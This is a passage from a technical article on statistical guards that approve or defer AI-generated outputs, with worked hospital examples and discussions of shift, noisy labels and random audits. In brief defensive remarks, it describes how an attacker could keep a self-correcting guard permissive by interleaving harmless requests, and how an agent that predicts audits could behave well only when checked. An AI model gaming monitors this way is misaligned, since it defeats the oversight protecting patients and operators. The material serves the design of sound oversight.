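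*The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2019) develops rules between these two approaches. They run the Benjamini–Hochberg rule within each batch, but set each batch's target based on earlier approvals. A simplified calculation shows how approvals in one batch can allow a higher target in the next. Suppose the overall target is 10%, each queue has 200 drafts, and the first queue runs at 5% and yields 120 approvals. The second queue can add at most 200 approvals, which would be 62.5% of the 320 total. It can therefore run at 8%, because 5% + 62.5% × 8% = 10%. If the first queue had yielded no approvals, the second would have to run at 5%. The paper's procedures can continue for any number of batches, and they find more real effects than procedures that test one item at a time.

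New items can also undo earlier approvals, which is a problem when approvals are final. When ten risky-looking items joined the ten-item queue earlier, items 4 and 5 dropped out of the approved set, but the guard might already have released them. In *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025) describe a method that never withdraws an approval but lets the guard reconsider deferred items as more arrive. They prove that the expected wrong share stays within the target at every time step if the items are independent draws from one source. The method suits a backlog in which deferred items wait for weeks, but in the hospital the radiologist may read the deferred drafts before the guard reconsiders them.

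Labels that arrive later can free part of the budget. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, adjust the cut-offs as true outcomes arrive, immediately or after a delay. The gain can be large because a good item can never become a wrong approval, so it need not count against the budget. If the guard allots 0.03 to each of 200 drafts and 180 prove to be good, the 20 bad ones use 0.6 of the budget instead of the 6 allotted to all 200. This requires bad-only p-values, whose limit applies to bad items alone. Lu and colleagues also construct conformal p-values for the online setting, where ordinary ones can fail because earlier p-values carry information about the calibration set and also influence later cut-offs.

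### A limit at every moment

An operator may need the pooled wrong share to stay low throughout the stream, not just on average or at the end. Khosravi and Huo (2026) design a guard for this in *Conformal Selective Acting*. They consider a small specialist language model that an organisation keeps retraining on its own data, such as a hospital's question-answering system. An automatic verifier determines whether each answer is bad, for instance by checking dosages against fixed rules.

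The guard considers 15 possible cut-offs for the risk score and keeps an account for each, as if it were betting that fewer than a fraction α of the answers below that cut-off are bad. Each account starts at 1. With a stake λ, every good answer below the cut-off multiplies the account by 1 + λα, and every bad one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α). If the cut-off lets through too many bad answers, the account's expected value cannot grow, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the account ever reaches 1/δ to δ. To cover 15 cut-offs at δ = 10%, the guard accepts a cut-off only after its account reaches 300. It then uses the loosest cut-off it has accepted.

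A new account takes a long time to reach 300 when the target is strict. With Khosravi and Huo's formula for the stake, it needs about 2,060 good answers in a row at a 5% target and about 35 at a 30% target. In their tests, calibration data gave the accounts a head start.

The theorem covers all times at once, with a margin that shrinks as the number of approvals N grows. Its main part is

$$\text{wrong share so far}\ \le\ \alpha+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)+\log\log N}{N}} ,$$

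where c is an unspecified constant. If c were 1, the margin would be about 9 percentage points after 500 approvals at δ = 10%, and it takes roughly four times as many approvals to halve it. The theorem states a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, which is 80% here. An early run of errors can therefore exceed the target without violating the theorem, although Khosravi and Huo's own argument for the method is that a hospital's contract leaves no room for such a run.

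In the live experiment, the researchers used five sets of questions and retrained four language models while the guard was running. After each round of 100 questions, they trained the model further on its correct answers. The table lists the averages over 20 runs.

| Test | Wrong if the guard approved everything | Target | Approved | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAD-QA (health licensing exam) | 28.5% | 20% | 0% | – |
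| HEAD-QA | 28.5% | 25% | 0% | – |
| HEAD-QA | 28.5% | 30% | 90.9% | 27.2% |
| MedQA (medical exam) | 28.7% | 25% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 19.0% | 15% | 64.7% | 10.1% |
| CaseHOLD (US case law) | 38.3% | 35% | 59.7% | 28.5% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 51.2% | 40% | 53.3% | 32.2% |

On HEAD-QA, the guard approved nothing at targets of 20% and 25%. At 30% it approved most answers, but a guard that approved everything would also have finished below 30%. The guard probably refused at the lower targets because the HEAD-QA score did not separate good answers from bad ones well enough. Khosravi and Huo instead say that no valid method can act when the model's overall error rate exceeds the target. That can't be true in general, because their guard did act under those conditions in the other four tests.

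In one MATH run, the pooled wrong share peaked at 57.7% even after 500 approvals, against a target of 40%. Khosravi and Huo did not count this as a violation because they counted only excesses beyond the theorem's margin for that test. The runs are also less independent than they look. The HEAD-QA runs, for example, replayed the same 4,000 answers five times each in different orders, and a repeated answer adds no new evidence that a cut-off is safe.

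The proof requires that a cut-off stay safe once it has become safe, but it does not require exchangeability. On MATH, the model's accuracy moved between 40% and 56% from round to round, and the highest safe cut-off fell three times. The basic version of the guard never withdraws a cut-off that has passed. Another version closes all accounts at fixed times and starts again, and after each restart it needs about 100 to 400 answers to regain a usable cut-off. In a separate test with questions in deliberately difficult orders, the guard stayed within the target in all 16 settings, but it approved nothing in nine of them.

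The method is useful only when the verifier's verdict comes too late or costs too much to obtain for every answer. If an automatic check can judge every answer before release, the operator can just hold back the answers that fail. Khosravi and Huo allow for late verdicts. They also prove a version in which the verifier checks a random fraction of the answers. Checking one in ten makes the wait for a cut-off up to ten times as long.

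### Correcting after each error

Some guards start approving at once and tighten the cut-off after each error they learn about. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a method of this kind called conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024. A parameter λ sets how strict the guard is. After each decision, the guard observes a loss ℓ, for instance 1 for a wrong approval and 0 otherwise, and updates

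$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

With α = 5%, one error makes the guard stricter by 0.95η, and each decision without an error relaxes it by 0.05η. It takes 19 such decisions to undo the effect of one error.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T decisions,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ell_t=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_{\text{end}}-\lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta T}.$$

If the guard makes no errors once λ reaches some safe level, λ can never rise far above that level, so the last term shrinks to zero as T grows. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any data, including data chosen by an adversary. Suppose λ starts at 0, the safe level is 1 and η is 0.05. The guard then makes at most 0.05T + 21 errors, or 26 in the first 100 decisions, 71 in the first 1,000 and 521 in the first 10,000.

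The 21 extra errors can all come at the beginning, or later if λ has drifted back down. An attacker who knows the rule could keep the guard permissive by submitting 19 harmless requests for every harmful one, and the average would stay at 5%. The average also covers all decisions, including deferrals, so it limits the joint error rate, not the wrong share.

Khosravi and Huo included two older long-run methods in their live tests. On MATH with a 40% target, these methods approved more than 70% of the answers, and 44.0% and 41.7% of their approvals were wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair because neither method is designed to limit the wrong share among approvals, but it does show what an operator might get by using one that way. The choice between the approaches depends on whether errors are reversible. A guard that corrects itself after errors can be useful from the first day. Khosravi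 and Huo's guard first waits for evidence, which makes more sense if one wrong approval could do lasting damage.

### More bad items, new users, new models

The batch bound assumes that the queue resembles the calibration set. Three common changes break this assumption, and they need different remedies.

The simplest change is a higher base rate of bad items. Statisticians call it label shift when the proportions of good and bad items change but the items within each group stay the same in kind. If the hospital's share of bad drafts rises from 10% to 20%, the limit for full-set p-values rises from 5% to about 10%, while bad-only p-values still meet the 5% target. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) points out that bad-only p-values meet the target even if the good items also change in kind.

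The same paper studies the benefits and limits of labelling a small random sample from the new stream. If experts at the hospital check 200 recent drafts and find 40 bad ones, the hospital can estimate the new base rate at 20%. It can then use bad-only p-values with a looser target of 25%, since 20% × 25% = 5%. The estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could be too low. If the true base rate is 25%, the limit on the expected wrong share is 6.25% rather than 5%.

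New users often change the mix of items without changing the risk of any given item. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) defines this as covariate shift: the distribution of the features x changes, but the distribution of outcomes for each x does not. Jin and Candès proposed to correct for it by weighting every item by how much more common its kind has become. With weights w, the p-value of queue item j becomes

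$$p^{w}_j=\frac{w_j+\sum_{\text{bad } i:\ s_i\le s_j} w_i}{w_j+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Suppose children's scans make up 10% of the 1,000 calibration drafts but 40% of the new queue. Each child's draft then gets a weight of 4 and each adult's draft a weight of 2/3. If two bad adult drafts and one bad child's draft look at least as safe as a new child's draft, its ordinary p-value is 4/1,001, or 0.004. Its weighted p-value is (4 + 4/3 + 4)/1,004, or 0.009, which is larger because the calibration set has relatively few children's drafts and each one counts for more. The smallest possible p-value for a child's draft is also about four times as large as it is without weighting.

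This works only if the weights are right. For one feature with two values, the hospital can find the weights by counting cases, but for whole images or texts it has to estimate them with another model. Weighting cannot help with a kind of scan that is missing from the calibration set.

### How far weighted p-values can miss the target

Even correct weights do not fully restore the guarantee of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. The proof for ordinary conformal p-values relies on the p-values tending to rise and fall together, and weights can destroy this pattern. Jin and Candès did not see the expected share of wrong approvals exceed the bound in their experiments, but they left open whether it could. Lim gives exactly calculated counterexamples in which it does.

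One of them has 80 calibration items, a queue of eight and a 10% target. The expected wrong share is 1.136 times the target, or 11.4%. The largest weight is 137 times the smallest, so a single calibration item can dominate the p-values. Lim also adapted the example to smaller calibration sets, which gave 1.069 times the target for 20 items and 1.103 times for 40. The excess grows with the number of calibration items because the weights also become more extreme. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is about 1.5 to 1.7 times the number of calibration items.

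The excess comes from good items that share a p-value close to the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off. If the calibration set happens to contain few heavily weighted items, the p-values of bad items fall, and the whole group of good items drops below the cut-off at the same time. Counting these good items raises the cut-off for everything else when the p-values of bad items are at their lowest.

For a calibration set of n items, a queue of m, a target α and a weight ratio B, Lim shows that the worst relative excess is of the order of

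$$\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{n\alpha}}$$

when this number is small. If the weights stay the same, more calibration data therefore helps, but slowly. For some distributions, the excess falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labelled items.

Lim's rule of thumb multiplies the square root by 0.17. It is unproven, but it covers all the worst cases that Lim's searches found with B at most a tenth of n. In the example with children's scans, B is 6. With 200 drafts in the queue, 1,000 calibration drafts and a 5% target, the rule allows the wrong share to exceed the target by 83%, which makes it about 9%. That is a larger excess than in any case Lim found, where the wrong share never exceeded 1.52 times the target. With 100,000 calibration drafts, the allowed excess falls to 8%, which makes the wrong share 5.4%.

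The counterexamples depend on an unusual arrangement of items, and errors in the estimated weights are probably a bigger danger in practice. An operator who wants an exact guarantee can use Jin and Candès's separate procedure for weighted data, which Lim recommends whenever items share a threshold.

Neither procedure helps if a new model writes the drafts. The same scan may now lead to a different draft with a different chance of being bad, so the assumption behind the weights no longer holds. Khosravi and Huo make this point about models that keep learning. The remedy is to label outputs of the new model and calibrate again. An operator who updates the model every week needs new labels each week, or a guard designed for changing models.

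### Mistaken labels

Calibration can also fail when the old labels are wrong. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, show that the effect depends on the direction of the mistakes. They added random errors to a numerical quality measure for 1,000 simulated calibration items. When the errors made items look better on average, the share of wrong approvals rose well above the target. Errors that averaged zero did not raise that share, but the guard found over 20% fewer good items.

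Random labelling mistakes make a guard too cautious, as the hospital's figures show. If it approves 60% of drafts at a wrong share of 5%, about 600 of the 1,000 calibration drafts lie below the cut-off, 30 of them bad. Suppose that experts label 5% of all drafts wrongly, regardless of quality. On average, they then label 28.5 of the 570 good drafts below the cut-off as bad, along with 28.5 of the 30 bad ones. The guard therefore counts 57 bad drafts instead of 30, estimates a wrong share of 9.5% and tightens the cut-off, although the true share is 5%.

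Careless reviewers make the opposite mistake. If they overlook half of the bad drafts at every score, the guard counts only half of the errors, and a nominal 5% target allows a true wrong share of about 10%. This case is more worrying for AI agents, because the labels may come from people who clicked "approve". In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a log of their decisions would label most of those commands as safe.

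If the operator knows how often labels are wrong, it is possible to correct for that. Suppose L of the K calibration items below the cut-off have the label "bad", and a fraction ε of labels are wrong in either direction. The estimated number of truly bad items is

$$\frac{L-\varepsilon K}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With L = 57, K = 600 and ε = 5%, this gives 30, the correct number. If the operator assumes an error rate of 4% instead, the result is 36, and the estimated wrong share rises from 5% to 6%. If the operator assumes 6%, the result is 24, and the estimated share falls to 4%.

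Yu and colleagues develop a more general correction, Robust Conformalized Selection, for tasks such as picking out the items that a classifier has labelled correctly. They treat each predicted class separately, which turns the problem of noisy labels into a form of covariate shift, and then estimate the number of wrong selections. Their proof is asymptotic, so it shows that the wrong share approaches its limit as the data grows but gives no guarantee for a calibration set of 1,000. An operator who can afford it may do better to have several experts recheck the low-scoring "good" drafts, since an overlooked error among them loosens the cut-off.

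### Auditing the approvals

All these corrections depend on noticing that something has changed. The guard's approvals make that difficult, because the hospital soon learns which deferred drafts were bad but gets no labels for the approved ones.

The labels of deferred drafts can even be misleading. Suppose a new model makes more mistakes, but its drafts get lower risk scores. Many bad drafts that the guard would once have deferred now pass. The deferred pile may then contain fewer bad drafts than before, which would look like an improvement to the hospital. The hospital can see a shift in the distribution of risk scores without any labels, and such shifts are worth watching for. But it cannot tell from the scores alone that drafts with the same score have become riskier.

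A random audit closes this gap. The hospital draws some approved drafts at random, and an expert reviews them without knowing what the guard decided. The fraction of bad drafts in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the pooled wrong share, whatever has happened to the model, the patients or the base rate. To estimate a share of around 5% to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, the sample size should be about

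$$k=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.05\times 0.95}{0.02^2}\approx 456 .$$

The hospital approves 120 drafts on each of 20 working days, or 2,400 a month. Because the sample would be a large share of these, a standard correction reduces the required sample to about 383 drafts. That is about 19 a day on top of the 80 the radiologist already reads.

The hospital can make these reviews more efficient by checking more of the drafts just below the cut-off, where errors are more likely. If it audits half of those and one in 20 of the others, each error found counts as 2 in the first group and as 20 in the second. Dividing the total by the number of approvals again gives an unbiased estimate. But if errors turn up among the safest-looking drafts, the estimate becomes erratic because each counts as 20. Khosravi and Huo use the same kind of weighting when their verifier checks only some answers.

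The sample has to be random, because complaints from doctors tend to reveal errors that are easy to notice, and an agent that could predict which actions the operator will audit could behave well only on those. Auditors can also make mistakes, and one who overlooks half of the bad drafts will report 5% when the true share is 10%.

An audit also finds errors only after the reports have been released. If the share of wrong approvals jumps from 5% to 10% on the first day of the month, the hospital releases six more bad reports a day than planned, or 120 by the time the monthly estimate is ready. Checking the results daily shortens the delay, but the operator then needs a test that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly, such as the betting accounts described above. Otherwise, chance fluctuations will sooner or later set off a false alarm.
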